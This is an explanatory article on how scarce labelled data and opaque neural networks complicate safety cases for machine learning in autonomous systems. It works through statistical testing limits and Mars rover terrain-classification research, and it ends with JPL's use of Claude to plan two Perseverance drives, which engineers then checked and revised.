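# Scarce labelled data and opaque models as obstacles to machine learning in safety-critical autonomous systems

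## What labels and interpretability do in showing that a system is safe

In machine learning, a computer adjusts a general-purpose program until its outputs fit a collection of examples. Engineers use it where rules are hard to write by hand, typically to recognise things in camera images. Such programs now steer, or help to steer, cars, aircraft, satellites and planetary rovers, and they read medical scans. Engineers call these systems safety-critical because a mistake can kill people or destroy very expensive equipment. Before one goes into service, somebody normally has to produce a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

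It is harder to show that a system is safe when its software comes from machine learning, because few labelled examples exist for the exact task and nobody can tell from the finished program why it produces a given output. Both problems matter more where the surroundings are hard to predict or model, as in space.

### Sand or firm ground

A rover might need to tell loose sand, in which its wheels can sink, from firm ground. Its software cuts each camera picture into small patches, and a model classifies each one as "sand" or "firm". Geologists first write the correct answer, called a label, beside each of 10,000 patches. Engineers use 8,000 of these patches to train the model, a neural network with perhaps millions of adjustable numbers, and keep the other 2,000 out of training as a test set. Training changes the numbers little by little so that the network's answers agree with the labels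 more often, a method called supervised learning. The engineers then run the trained network on the test set and count the mistakes. If there are 20, the measured error rate is 1%.

Labels are used both to train the network and to measure how well it performs. Much research aims to reduce the number of labels needed for training. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes self-supervised learning, in which a network learns to fill in a deleted part of an image from the rest of it. This step needs no labels, and a network prepared this way may then need only a few hundred labelled patches to learn about sand. The 2,000 labelled test patches are still necessary, because we can't count the network's wrong answers without knowing the right ones.

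Simulators partly avoid the shortage of labelled data. The program that generates a simulated landscape records where it places the sand, so engineers have labels for both training and measuring performance. However, those measurements only cover performance in the simulator.

How scarce labels are depends heavily on the task. The National Academies point out that when a car predicts where a pedestrian will walk, the correct answer can be recorded a few seconds later without anyone having to label it. A rover finds out whether a patch of ground is sand by driving onto it, which its operators want to avoid. Labels from elsewhere are of limited help, because a task-specific label has to match the task, sensor and setting in which the system will work. Photographs of beaches on Earth are plentiful, but they match none of these for a rover.

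The 1% error rate also holds only for patches like those in the test set. If the rover drives into a region where the sand lies under a thin crust, the network's inputs differ from anything in training or testing, a problem called distribution shift. The National Academies list three causes: gaps in the training data, training data from simulations, and a change in how common the rare cases are. The last is harmful because training tends to favour accuracy on common cases over accuracy on rare ones. Engineers try to contain the problem by stating an operating domain, which is the weather, terrain, lighting and other conditions in which the system is meant to work. But in what the committee calls open worlds, new things appear even inside the stated domain.

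Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a model gets from its input to its output. Large networks have little of it. An engineer can print out every number in a network without learning how it recognizes sand. Suppose that all the sand patches came from pictures taken in the late afternoon, with long shadows. A network that outputs "sand" wherever it finds a long shadow will do well both in training and on the test set, because the test patches came from the same afternoons. A cue like this, which predicts the right answer in the training data but has no real connection with it, is called a shortcut. The National Academies describe a real system for telling bears from dogs that used snow in the background as evidence for a bear.

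One way to look for shortcuts is to generate an explanation of why the model gave a particular output. For images, this is often a saliency map, which marks the parts of the image said to have influenced the output. Explanations also need testing, because they can be false. For example, a map may highlight the sand when the network's answer depends on the shadow.

### Counting trials without a failure

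The number of labelled tests needed to show that a system is safe enough is easiest to calculate for the best possible result, in which nothing goes wrong.

Let p be the failure rate that the engineers want to rule out. If the true rate is p, one trial passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent trials all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is very nearly e^(−np). If the true rate is worse than p, a clean run is less likely still. So after n passes and no failures, the engineers can reject "the rate is p or worse" with confidence 1 − α once e^(−np) has fallen to α. Taking logarithms gives

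n ≈ ln(1/α) / p

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and ln 20 is very nearly 3, so the number of trials is about 3/p. To show that the network misjudges fewer than one patch in 1,000, the engineers need to test it on about 3,000 labelled patches without a single mistake. If it made no mistakes on the 2,000-patch test set, they could claim only an error rate below about one in 670. If it makes one mistake, they need roughly 4,700 patches to support the one-in-1,000 claim. If they retrain the network to fix the mistake, they have to restart the count because the earlier results apply to a different network.

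Labelling 3,000 patches is only a nuisance, but civil aviation requires far more evidence. The best-known target for airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion (10⁹) hours of operation. With p at one in a billion per hour, the rule gives about 3 billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years for one aircraft and more than three centuries for a thousand aircraft flying day and night.

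It is tempting to call the target absurd. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a calculation of what it means in practice: a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure, and that is from one critical system among the many on board. Put that way it seems rather modest. (The official target left software faults out of the count. Littlewood and Strigini thought it unreasonable to exempt software where the rest of the risk has a number on it.)

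Their paper is one of two from 1993 that established this argument for software, long before neural networks were good at vision. The other is *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli. Butler and Finelli started from the same formula and calculated how long testers should expect to wait for a first failure. If a system has a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, the expected wait with one copy on test is 10¹⁰ hours, or over a million years. With 10,000 copies it is 114 years, and they remarked that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten copies.

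Littlewood and Strigini calculated how strongly an observer should believe that a program will keep running without failure. An observer who starts with no opinion and watches the program run for some number of hours without failure should give even odds that it will do so for the same number of hours again. To give even odds on a billion hours without failure, the observer must already have watched a billion. This question is slightly different from the confidence calculation, but the answer has the same order of magnitude.

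Both papers also considered the obvious ways around the problem. One is to find bugs, fix them and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli did this for six experimental programs and found that discovering the last bug that kept each program from meeting the aviation target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the majority decide. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two of them fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But the failures are not independent. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson that Butler and Finelli discuss, 27 separately written versions ran on a million inputs and failed together much more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini attribute part of this to some inputs being hard for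 everybody. The failures of three networks trained on the same labelled patches would presumably be no more independent, and might well be less so.

Computers have become much faster since 1993, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that very long simulated tests had become feasible. But they thought this shifts the doubt to the test equipment and to whatever decides whether each answer is right, since people must now trust both. A second program can often check the answers of a program that controls a valve, but checking an answer about a patch of Martian ground requires a label that someone has to supply. Littlewood and Strigini also complained that readers credited them with a fixed ceiling on what tests can show. They had set none, because the limit depends on the system, the evidence, and how much testing somebody is willing to pay for.

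The 3/p rule is, if anything, generous, because it holds only under three conditions.

Test results apply to a system only while it stays the same, and in an open world it can't do so for long. The National Academies want such systems to run in an "outer loop", in which engineers detect novelties, collect data on them and retrain. Each round of retraining produces a different network, and strictly speaking the old test record applies only to the old network. Similarity between the two networks is weak grounds for carrying the record over, because Littlewood and Strigini noted that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity between two programs, and a repair can introduce a fault worse than the one it removes.

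The trials have to be independent. A camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 3,000 in five minutes, but if the rover spent those five minutes crossing one dune, the pictures are closer to one trial than to 3,000.

The test conditions also have to be representative of use. Suppose that one patch in 100 on the real route is crusted sand, that the test set contained none, and that the network gets half of these patches wrong. Its true error rate is then at least one in 200, five times the rate of one in 1,000 that 3,000 flawless trials seemed to show. Nothing in the test record would reveal this. Engineers can list the conditions in a well-mapped factory and sample from them, but they have to guess the conditions in a place that no machine has visited. The National Academies similarly conclude in a formal finding that the validity of learned components rests on assumptions that nobody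 can check before deployment, especially for the components meant to detect novelty.

### Reading the code instead

Conventional safety engineering allows airliners to carry a great deal of software without testing it for 340,000 years. Engineers list the hazards, write a safety requirement for each one, break it down into requirements for individual pieces of software, and then write the code. At each step they check the result against the previous step. Checking that a system meets its written specification is called verification, and checking that it does what is needed in its real setting is called validation. This process lets engineers trace a line of code back to the hazard it guards against.

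Reading the code helps because code determines what the system does even in cases nobody has tested. If a line closes a valve whenever the pressure exceeds a limit, an engineer who reads it knows what will happen at every pressure, including those that never came up in a test. Formal verification goes further by proving mathematically that a property holds for every input in a stated range.

How much the trail contributes to safety is debatable even for ordinary software. Littlewood and Strigini quote the aviation software guidance of the time, which set no numerical requirement for software errors because no available method could support one, and prescribed good practice instead. They considered this insufficient. Eighteen years later, they were still astonished that engineers could not agree on what can be inferred about software's reliability from its developers having followed the recommended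 practices. The trail is still the existing way to show that software is safe, and a trained network interrupts it in two places.

Tasks such as recognising a pedestrian have no full specification. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) repeats a question from earlier work about what such a specification would be. People can give some rules and many examples, and the examples become the training set. But a specification covers an unlimited number of cases, while a training set covers only the cases in it and may not be representative of the others. A learned component also has no code that anyone can usefully read. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by specialists from Airbus, Thales, Renault and other mostly French organisations, states that data determine the behaviour of a learned component,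 whereas instructions determine the behaviour of a classical one. It includes explainability and the quality and representativeness of data in its list of seven main challenges.

Salay and Czarnecki tried to quantify the effect of lacking one of the two things. The car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, recommends 83 software methods. They asked which of the methods for verification or testing would remain usable in each case, and counted highly recommended methods double.

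| What the engineers have | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| Readable software, no specification | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, unreadable software | 26% | 97% |

The second row shows that engineers who can't read the software lose about three quarters of the verification methods, such as inspections and walkthroughs, but keep nearly all the testing. However, the 3/p rule limits testing, and testing a perception system uses up labels. Because the percentages only count methods and don't measure how much safety each one delivers, the real loss could be larger or smaller. The National Academies similarly conclude that formal methods do not scale to large vision networks, so verification is "forced to rely on testing".

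On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, an error rate of 5% is considered excellent, while critical subsystems in conventional engineering must have failure rates below one in a billion. The committee considers this gap essentially impossible to close by statistical learning alone.

### How each shortage makes the other worse

In Littlewood and Strigini's calculation, an observer who has good reason to believe in a design beforehand needs less testing to become confident in it. In one of their examples, the aim is a median of a million hours to the first failure, but the testers can run only 1,000 hours of tests. The observer then has to believe in the million hours more or less from the start. With so little testing, nearly all the confidence has to come from knowledge of the design. For ordinary software, engineers can look for that knowledge in a simple structure, readable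 code, or a long record with similar products. A rover team with only a few hundred labelled patches especially needs such knowledge, but an opaque network offers very little of it.

A model's opacity also increases the number of labels needed to test it. The National Academies favour splitting the operating domain into scenarios and verifying performance in each one, because an overall average can hide a disastrous failure in a rare scenario. Suppose the rover team distinguishes five kinds of terrain and four kinds of lighting. That makes 20 scenarios, and at 3,000 flawless trials each, the team needs 60,000 labels. If the engineers could see from the network itself that lighting has no effect on its answers, they could merge the scenarios that differ only in lighting and would need only 15,000. Because they can't, they have to test the effect of lighting, along with shadows, dust on the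 lens, camera angle, and anything else the network might use as a shortcut. If engineers know that a network uses snow to recognise bears, they need only some pictures of bears without snow, but otherwise they must first think of snow as a possible shortcut.

Even a partial view into the network would help. The committee compares explanation methods to debuggers, which programmers use to find errors, and adds that both take a lot of human labour, so people who can examine explanations are in short supply, as are people who can label data.

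### Spacecraft, carmakers and the research agenda

In *Next-Gen Machine Learning Supported Diagnostic Systems for Spacecraft*, Vlontzos, Sutherland and colleagues (2021) identify both obstacles for spacecraft, a lack of labelled data for each task and the limited interpretability of current systems. They observe that fully autonomous machines work mostly in controlled environments, where the designers have almost complete information, whereas spacecraft face conditions that are hard to control or predict and sometimes hard to understand scientifically. There are few chances to test live, and every test flown as a payload is expensive. They propose an ultrasound probe that crew members could use to examine one another without a doctor. Because the effects of long exposure to cosmic radiation on the body are not fully known, they expect learned models to fail on some of the cases that arise.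 The paper is a short workshop contribution that doesn't measure the problem, but the arithmetic above suggests that they identified the right two obstacles.

For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten people who work on critical applications of machine learning, mostly in the car and telecommunications industries, and grouped the problems they described into 17 challenges. Six of the ten described missing requirements on how varied the data should be, or on when a data set is complete. One had a requirement to collect data "under varying weather conditions" and asked what that means. Another wanted to know how much of the data should be collected in darkness, rain and snow. Without answers to these questions about the operating domain, nobody can say whether a test set is representative.

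Four interviewees called their models black boxes. The study found that some of this opacity is commercial, which the theoretical literature tends to miss. One engineer explained, "We have a supplier and they don't want to tell us." Ten interviews, with participants whom the companies' contact people helped to choose, can't show how common this is. But commercial secrecy does mean that better tools for looking inside networks would not solve the whole problem.

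The National Academies identify ten research gaps, four of which bear directly on scarce data and opaque models. Engineers lack tools for specifying and collecting the data a component needs, and very few safety-critical applications have public benchmark data sets. The committee also asks for practical ways to prevent or at least detect shortcut learning, and for explanation methods that scale. Three more gaps concern the evidence for safety: verification that works on networks of realistic size, evaluation of whole systems in their real setting, and metrics for specific tasks and scenarios instead of one general score. The remaining three concern new learning algorithms and better ways to represent and calibrate a model's uncertainty.

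Guidelines from the European project ENFIELD, published on 21 October 2026, cover space systems, Earth observation and new forms of air transport. Ignacio Vidal Franco of Boeing Spain and Stelios Neophytides (2026) argue in *Guidelines for Space, Earth Observation, and AAM AI-based Solution Development* that technical performance alone is not enough for operational use. They also want, among other things, explainability, traceability, representative data sets, tests under distribution shift, and a deterministic fallback.

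A fallback is a simpler, trusted behaviour that takes over when the model cannot be trusted. A runtime monitor decides when to make the switch by watching the model in use, and it signals when people or other software should not rely on the model's output. For the rover, the fallback might be to stop and wait for instructions from Earth. A fallback reduces the reliability that must be shown for the model itself, and so the amount of testing needed. Littlewood and Strigini mention British nuclear guidelines under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so separate safeguards have to provide the rest of the required reliability. By the 3/p rule, showing a failure rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 failure-free trials, which requires many labels but far less testing than 340,000 years of operation.

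The monitor then has to work. One of the engineers whom Heyn and colleagues interviewed objected that safety had only moved from the model to the monitor, when the two together ought to provide it. A monitor that must recognise unfamiliar situations is also often a learned model, which needs its own labelled examples. The National Academies call the idea of collecting such examples paradoxical, because once engineers have a set of novel inputs, they will usually want to train on them, and the inputs will then no longer be novel.

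## Mars rovers that must recognise dangerous ground

The sand classifier in the worked example is invented, but NASA's Spirit rover did get permanently stuck in a sand trap on Mars in 2009. A later rover, Curiosity, nearly got stuck in sand at Hidden Valley, and pointed rocks have punctured its aluminium wheels. *AI4MARS* (Swan, Atha and colleagues, 2021) cites these cases as reasons for building software that can distinguish types of ground.

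Rovers can already find many hazards from geometry alone. Two side-by-side cameras photograph the same scene, and software matches points between the pictures. Nearby points shift more between the pictures than distant ones, so the software can calculate each point's distance from its shift. It then uses these distances to build a height map that shows boulders, ledges and steep slopes. This method needs no labelled data, and an engineer can check every step of the calculation. But the map can't distinguish level soft sand from level firm soil, because it records only height.

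Human drivers on Earth tell safe ground from dangerous ground by eye, using the rover's photographs, and they sometimes get it wrong. Maimone, Verma and colleagues, in *Roving on the Edge*, describe an example from autumn 2024, when NASA's newest rover, Perseverance, was climbing out of Jezero Crater. Its planners at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) expected a 15–20° slope called Summerland Trail to be easy because it looked like ground that both Perseverance and Curiosity had crossed before. But the soil gave the wheels very little grip, and drive after drive stopped early. The rover got up only after the planners tried driving across the slope and backwards, and moved to a side where rocks poked through. At another site the wheels slipped by more than 94%, and the scientists gave up on the rock they had wanted to reach. Labels that people assign from photographs can contain the same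 kind of mistake.

### Labels from volunteers

JPL had earlier asked its own experts to label Martian images for training, but they had time for only a few thousand labels at most. For AI4Mars, Swan and colleagues turned to volunteers on Zooniverse, a website where members of the public help with research. The researchers limited the task to four kinds of ground: soil, bedrock, sand and "big rock", meaning a rock more than 30 cm high and at least 50 cm wide. After a short online tutorial, simple enough for a ten-year-old, each volunteer outlined regions in an image and named the kind of ground in each. About ten people worked on each of some 35,000 images from Spirit, Opportunity and Curiosity. This produced about 326,000 labels, counting one person's marking of one whole image as one label.

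The volunteers often disagreed, so the team merged their answers pixel by pixel. A pixel received a terrain type only if at least three people had chosen that type and they made up more than 65% of those who had labelled the pixel. If six people call a pixel soil, one calls it sand and one calls it bedrock, soil has 75% of the votes and the pixel is labelled soil. With three votes for soil, two for sand and one for bedrock, soil has only 50% and the pixel stays unlabelled. The merged training set therefore has no labels for ground on which people disagreed this much.

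Agreement doesn't guarantee that a label is right. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *S5Mars*, point out mislabelled regions in AI4Mars and blame inconsistent standards among the volunteers. They also list soil and sand among the types that are easy to confuse, and geometry can't distinguish the two. A professional team labelled their own data set of 6,000 images, spending about 30 minutes on each, or some 3,000 hours in all. The team still left about half of the pixels blank because they weren't confident enough to name them.

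Swan and colleagues collected a separate test set of about 1,500 labels from about ten rover drivers and mission scientists, with three experts labelling each image. For Curiosity, they chose just over 320 images from seven kinds of landscape, including dunes and sandy pits, to cover the variety along the rover's route. They trained a standard image network on the merged volunteer labels for Curiosity, and it scored 96.67% on the experts' labels.

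The 96% figure is the share of test pixels that the network labelled correctly, counting only pixels to which all three experts gave the same label. The experts were instructed to label only ground they felt sure about, and the team had removed poor images, most of them taken near dusk. The figure therefore describes performance on ground that specialists find easy to identify, in decent light, along the route of a rover whose other images were used for training. Swan and colleagues reasonably present it as a baseline for a new data set, but as evidence for a safety case it omits most of the conditions that would worry a rover team.

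### A hazard that covers one pixel in a hundred

Suppose a test set contains a million labelled pixels, of which 10,000 show a dangerous crusted sand and the rest show firm ground. A network that labels every pixel "firm" is 99% accurate but misses all the dangerous pixels. A second network finds 9,000 of the dangerous pixels but also marks 20,000 firm pixels as dangerous. It labels 979,000 pixels correctly, so its accuracy is 97.9%. A rover driver would prefer the second network despite its lower accuracy.

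Recall, the share of pixels of a given type that the network finds, is a better measure for this purpose. It is 0% for the first network and 90% for the second.

The published results contain milder versions of this. Swan and colleagues also trained a network without merging labels, picking one volunteer's label at random for each image. Its overall accuracy was only 94.97%, but it missed 3.5% of the sand pixels, while the network with 96.67% accuracy missed 6.5%. The more accurate network classified most of the sand it missed as bedrock, which is a worse error than mistaking bedrock for sand.

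The effect is larger in *Mixed-domain Training Improves Multi-Mission Terrain Segmentation* (2022), where Vincent, Yepremyan and colleagues trained networks on images from both Curiosity and Perseverance and tested them on each rover's images separately. With ordinary training, a network reached 79.5% accuracy on Perseverance's images but found only 12% of the big-rock pixels. Giving more weight in training to rare terrain types and to types the network was missing raised that share to 48% and lowered accuracy to 77.2%.

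The same experiments also measured distribution shift between two Mars rovers. The best network scored 97% on Curiosity's images and 79.6% on Perseverance's. A shortage of labels explains part of the gap, since there were 16,064 training images from Curiosity and only 1,321 from Perseverance. Perseverance had explored 5 sites by then, compared with Curiosity's 77. Adding Curiosity's images to the training data improved the score on Perseverance's by about six percentage points, but most of the gap remained.

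These tests are also much smaller than they look. Neighbouring pixels are not independent trials for the 3/p rule, because the network uses each pixel's surroundings to classify it. A few hundred Curiosity images, with about a million pixels each, therefore provide far fewer trials than pixels. Counting places instead gives very small numbers. The Perseverance test set had 49 images, all taken within four Martian days, and big rocks appear in just two images of the Curiosity test set. Even if a network got both of those completely right, and they counted as two independent trials, its true failure rate on such scenes could be as high as 78%, because a network that fails that often still passes two trials in a row about one time in twenty.

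### Starting from unlabelled pictures

The count of two images comes from *Mars Terrain Segmentation with Less Labels* (Goh, Chen and Wilson, 2022), which concerns the other use of labels, training. Mars missions send back far more pictures than anyone can label, so Goh and colleagues wanted to know how few labels would be enough if the network had first learned something about images in general. They used contrastive pretraining, a form of self-supervised learning.

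The computer takes a batch of unlabelled photographs and makes two altered copies of each, for example by cropping, distorting or blurring it. The network converts every copy into a list of numbers. Training then adjusts the network so that two copies of the same photograph get similar lists and copies of different photographs get dissimilar ones. For each copy, the quantity to make small is

loss = −ln( e^(s/τ) / Σ e^(sₖ/τ) )

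where s is the similarity between the copy and its partner, the sum runs over all the other copies in the batch including the partner, and τ is a constant that sets how strongly differences in similarity count. Similarity is 1 when two lists point in the same direction.

Two photographs give four copies, so each copy is compared with one partner from the same photograph and two copies of the other photograph. With τ = 0.5, if all three are equally similar to it, the fraction is one third and the loss is about 1.10. If the similarity is 0.9 for the partner and 0.1 for each of the others, the fraction rises to about 0.71 and the loss drops to 0.34. To reduce the loss, the network has to detect features that survive cropping and blurring, such as texture and shape, and nobody has to label the photographs. Real batches contain thousands of photographs, because the task is harder, and the network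 learns more, when each copy is compared with many that don't match it.

Engineers then attach a small untrained part that assigns a terrain type to each pixel, and train the whole network on the labelled images they have. Goh and colleagues did this with 161 labelled images, 1% of the Curiosity training set, and reached 91.1% accuracy. The same network reached 81.9% when it started from random weights, so pretraining roughly halved the errors.

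Contrastive pretraining takes a lot of computation, so Goh and colleagues downloaded a network that other researchers had pretrained on everyday photographs. They did no pretraining on the archive of unlabelled Mars images. Their result therefore shows only the benefit of learning from pictures taken on Earth. Their nine-point gain is also over a network that started from random numbers, which is a weak baseline. Vincent and colleagues compared contrastive pretraining with ordinary pretraining on labelled everyday photographs, and on Curiosity's images both kept accuracy above 90% even with 1% of the labels. Most of the nine-point gain probably comes from starting with a network that has already learned from some large set of pictures, whatever the pretraining method. On Perseverance's images, where labels were scarcer, contrastive pretraining did clearly better, at 79.6% against 74.5%.

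Pretraining also helped least with big rocks, the terrain type where help was most needed. When trained on fewer than about 3,200 labelled images, neither of Goh and colleagues' networks could detect big rocks at a reasonable rate. A few hundred images are enough to learn soil and bedrock, which are common, but they may contain very few big rocks.

By 2026, starting with a large pretrained network had become the usual approach. Two papers from that year build on DINOv2, a general vision network trained without labels, and examine what a rover team could add to it.

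### Wheel slip as a label

*Learning to Drive on Mars* (Chiu, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) takes its labels from the Perseverance rover. AI4Mars records what the ground looks like to people, but a driver wants to know how it will behave under a six-wheeled vehicle weighing about a tonne. Perseverance has been measuring that since it landed.

The measurement compares two estimates of the rover's movement. One comes from counting wheel turns, and the other, called visual odometry, comes from tracking how features of the landscape shift between photographs. Slip is the distance between the two estimated positions, divided by the distance the wheels should have covered. If the wheels turn enough to cover 10 metres but the photographs show that the rover advanced only 7, the slip is 0.3.

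Chiu and colleagues assembled data from about 500 Martian days of driving, including 45 km of tracks and 43,000 images. They projected the wheel tracks back into pictures taken before the rover drove over the ground, which gave each patch under the wheels a slip value without anyone having to outline it by hand.

Perseverance has rarely slipped badly because its drivers choose good ground, so its record contains many examples of safe terrain and very few of dangerous terrain. A network trained to predict the slip value directly can do well by always predicting a low one. Chiu and colleagues therefore trained a network on top of DINOv2 to rank patches of ground by how much the rover slipped on them. They also trained it to separate driven ground from patches that human planners or the rover's software had avoided, such as boulders and sand ripples. A second part of the training linked each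 stretch of ground to the rover's tilt, suspension angles and vibrations while crossing it.

A small final network estimates three values for each pixel: a slip that the true value should exceed nine times in ten (q₁₀), a middle value (q₅₀), and one it should exceed only one time in ten (q₉₀). The hazard score is

score = max(q₉₀ − q₁₀, q₅₀)

Two patches of ground can have the same middle estimate of 0.10 but different scores. A range of 0.05 to 0.15 gives a score of 0.10, while a range of 0.05 to 0.60 gives 0.55, so the planning software will avoid the second patch despite its low middle estimate. Uncertainty therefore counts as a hazard, which makes the score a simple runtime monitor. However, the network learned its uncertainty from the same careful driving record, and the experiment does not show how wide the range would be on a type of ground unlike any in that record.

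The team tested the system on 35 days of driving kept out of training. They counted a pixel as hazardous if slip there was unusually high or if it showed protruding rocks. Given a random hazardous pixel and a random safe one, the system scored the hazardous one higher about 87% of the time, compared with about 82% for the best earlier method. At the threshold the team reported, 83.5% of the pixels the system marked as hazardous were hazardous, and it found 69.5% of all hazardous pixels (its recall). Some of the hazards were rocks, which the height map can be used to find anyway, so the recall figure doesn't measure how much of the soft ground the system would catch.

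Without the part of the training that linked images to tilt and suspension, the 87% fell to 72%. Chiu and colleagues conclude that images alone do not determine slip, which agrees with what happened at Summerland Trail.

They also connected the network to a version of Perseverance's flight software on a test rover on Earth. The rover steered around boulders even though the network had been trained entirely on Martian data, which is encouraging about distribution shift. But the ground was mostly flat and the obstacles were large rocks, so the trial gave little evidence about sand. The network ran on a separate machine that sent its results to the test rover's computer, which was too weak to run it.

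This approach removes much of the labelling work and produces labels that match the rover's task, sensor and planet. It can't supply the missing examples of the most dangerous ground, because a rover that drove onto such ground often enough to collect them would soon get trapped.

### New skills by radio

The second of the 2026 papers, *MANTLE* (Durai and Doran, 2026), proposes a way to add recognition tasks to a rover after landing. A rover may work for more than a decade, and its team will think of new things for it to recognise, but the radio link from Earth is slow and sending a large network takes up much of its capacity. The rover would therefore keep one general network on board, a small version of DINOv2, unchanged. Engineers on Earth would train and send only small add-on networks, called heads, each of which turns the general network's output into answers for one task.

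The sizes support the idea because the heads are much smaller than the general network, which has about 22 million adjustable numbers and takes up about 85 megabytes. A head that classifies landforms takes up 0.4 megabytes, and one that outlines boulders takes up 2.9. Rounding the numbers more coarsely could shrink the heads to about 0.1 and 0.8 megabytes.

Durai and Doran built both heads. The landform head sorts pictures taken from orbit into seven types, such as craters and dunes. It sorted 92.56% of 336 test images correctly but found only 72% of the debris thrown out by impacts. The boulder head marks boulders in Curiosity's photographs. To label its training data, one AI model picked out images containing boulders, another drew the outlines, and people corrected them. The head's score is the area where the predicted and labelled boulders overlap, divided by the total area that either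 covers, so a perfect match scores 1. It scored 0.753 on the images used for checking during development and 0.735 on 53 images from later in the mission.

Durai and Doran kept all the pictures from the same Martian day together when they divided the images, and they took the final test images from later terrain. Pictures from one day often show the same rocks from slightly different positions, so splitting them between training and test would mean testing the network on rocks it had already learned. The small drop in score from 0.753 to 0.735 is therefore evidence that the head works on new ground, at least in one region and on 53 images.

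Freezing the general network also makes testing easier. Adding a head doesn't change the general network or the other heads, so their outputs for a given image stay the same and their test records still apply, whereas retraining the general network would mean testing every head again. The new head still needs its own labelled test set. Nobody has yet run the system on hardware like a rover's or measured how much the coarser rounding reduces accuracy. Stereo cameras already handle boulders fairly well, and detecting soft sand would require another head and its own labelled images.

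### The software that drives Perseverance

Perseverance steers with a conventional program, Enhanced Autonomous Navigation (ENav), and none of these networks steers a rover on Mars. According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead* (2025), more than 90% of the rover's journey has relied on autonomous driving. Maimone and colleagues give the same figure, but their breakdown by driving mode puts 75% of the distance in the mode that steers around obstacles and 23% in one that follows a path sent from Earth. The higher figure is presumably based on a broader definition of autonomous driving.

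ENav runs in a repeating cycle as the rover moves. It first uses a pair of stereo images to build a height map of the ground up to 15 metres ahead. It then lists many candidate paths and ranks them by how well each leads towards the goal. Starting with the best-ranked path, it checks them in order for safety using an algorithm called Approximate Clearance Evaluation (ACE). According to *MLNav* (2022), ENav stops searching when it has at least one safe path and has used up a set number of ACE checks.

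ACE checks whether the rover would scrape its belly on a rock, tilt too far or bend its suspension beyond the limit. Calculating exactly how six wheels will settle on rough ground takes too long on the rover's slow computer. Otsu and Ghosh (2018), in *Fast Approximate Clearance Evaluation for Rovers with Articulated Suspension Systems*, instead calculate bounds, such as the smallest clearance that could occur, and guarantee that the true value is never worse than the bound. As a result, ACE sometimes rejects a path that was fine. The guarantee applies to every height map, tested or not, but it covers only how the rover fits the shape of the ground, not whether the ground will hold.

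Because ENav consists of readable rules, its engineers can change its behaviour in ways they understand. When the rover landed, the software was set to avoid slopes above 16°, a limit based on how a test rover had performed in pure sand dunes on Earth. In spring 2024, this limit and dense rocks prevented all autonomous driving for two months. The engineers raised the limit after checking in simulations that this would not worsen overall performance. They could not adjust a terrain network in the same way, because they could not find a value for maximum tilt inside it.

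Published descriptions suggest that the rovers have no learned terrain classifier on board. Swan and colleagues wrote shortly before Perseverance landed that its perception was purely classical. Maimone and colleagues describe the 14 changes in the 2025 update to the driving software as new limits, command sequences and code for navigation and for finding the rover's position on a map, and they still describe hazard detection in terms of stereo vision. In 2026 Chiu and colleagues called terrain assessment on planetary rovers largely geometric and offered their network as an addition. A learned terrain classifier called SPOC is used for Curiosity, but it runs on Earth, where people can look at its output.

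JPL researchers have suggested using a learned component where it could do little harm. Del Sesto, Toupet and colleagues (2020) proposed methods that estimate from the height map which candidate paths are likely to pass ACE, so that ENav can check those first. *MLNav* develops the same idea with a learned model. If the model ranks the paths badly, the rover wastes time on checks or takes a longer route, but it still drives only on paths that pass ACE. Because the safety argument doesn't depend on the model, engineers don't need thousands of labelled trials to show that the model is safe. This approach only works where a trusted check exists, and there isn't one for soft sand.

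Perseverance uses cruder protections against sand. Planners on Earth mark areas that the rover must avoid. While it drives, the rover uses visual odometry to measure slip and stops if the slip exceeds a limit. This is a runtime monitor with a fallback, and it needs no labelled data, but it reacts only once the wheels are on the dangerous ground.

The monitor can also fail, because it needs visible features to track. In late 2024 Perseverance crossed 75 metres of ground with so few features that visual odometry failed 34 times, which was 42% of all its failures in the mission up to December 2025. After two drives stopped early, the planners switched off the usual protection and required only one successful measurement every 20 metres. They could justify that limit because the ground was firm and, according to its mechanical specification, the rover can still free itself after 20 metres of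 wheel motion without progress. If a network had started to fail on such ground, it's hard to see what they could have used to choose a safe replacement limit.

### Two drives planned by Claude

In December 2025, JPL used a very large and opaque model in a different role, to place the waypoints for two of Perseverance's drives. The model was Claude, made by Anthropic. Waypoints are fixed locations where the rover takes up new instructions. Planners on Earth normally place them, and ENav can steer around obstacles between them. *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) gives the distances as 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

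Claude used high-resolution orbital images and terrain-slope data to identify bedrock, boulder fields, sand ripples and similar features, and to plot a continuous route. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that JPL's engineers first supplied data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude then built the route from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its own plan, and wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, the format the planners use.

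The engineers ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables to confirm that the flight software would accept the commands, to predict the rover's positions and to look for hazards. They also reviewed the route themselves and made small changes. Anthropic describes one, in a narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides. Ground-level images showed the ripples more clearly, and the drivers divided the route there more finely than Claude had. According to Anthropic, Claude had not received those images, although JPL says that the AI used the same imagery and data as human planners.

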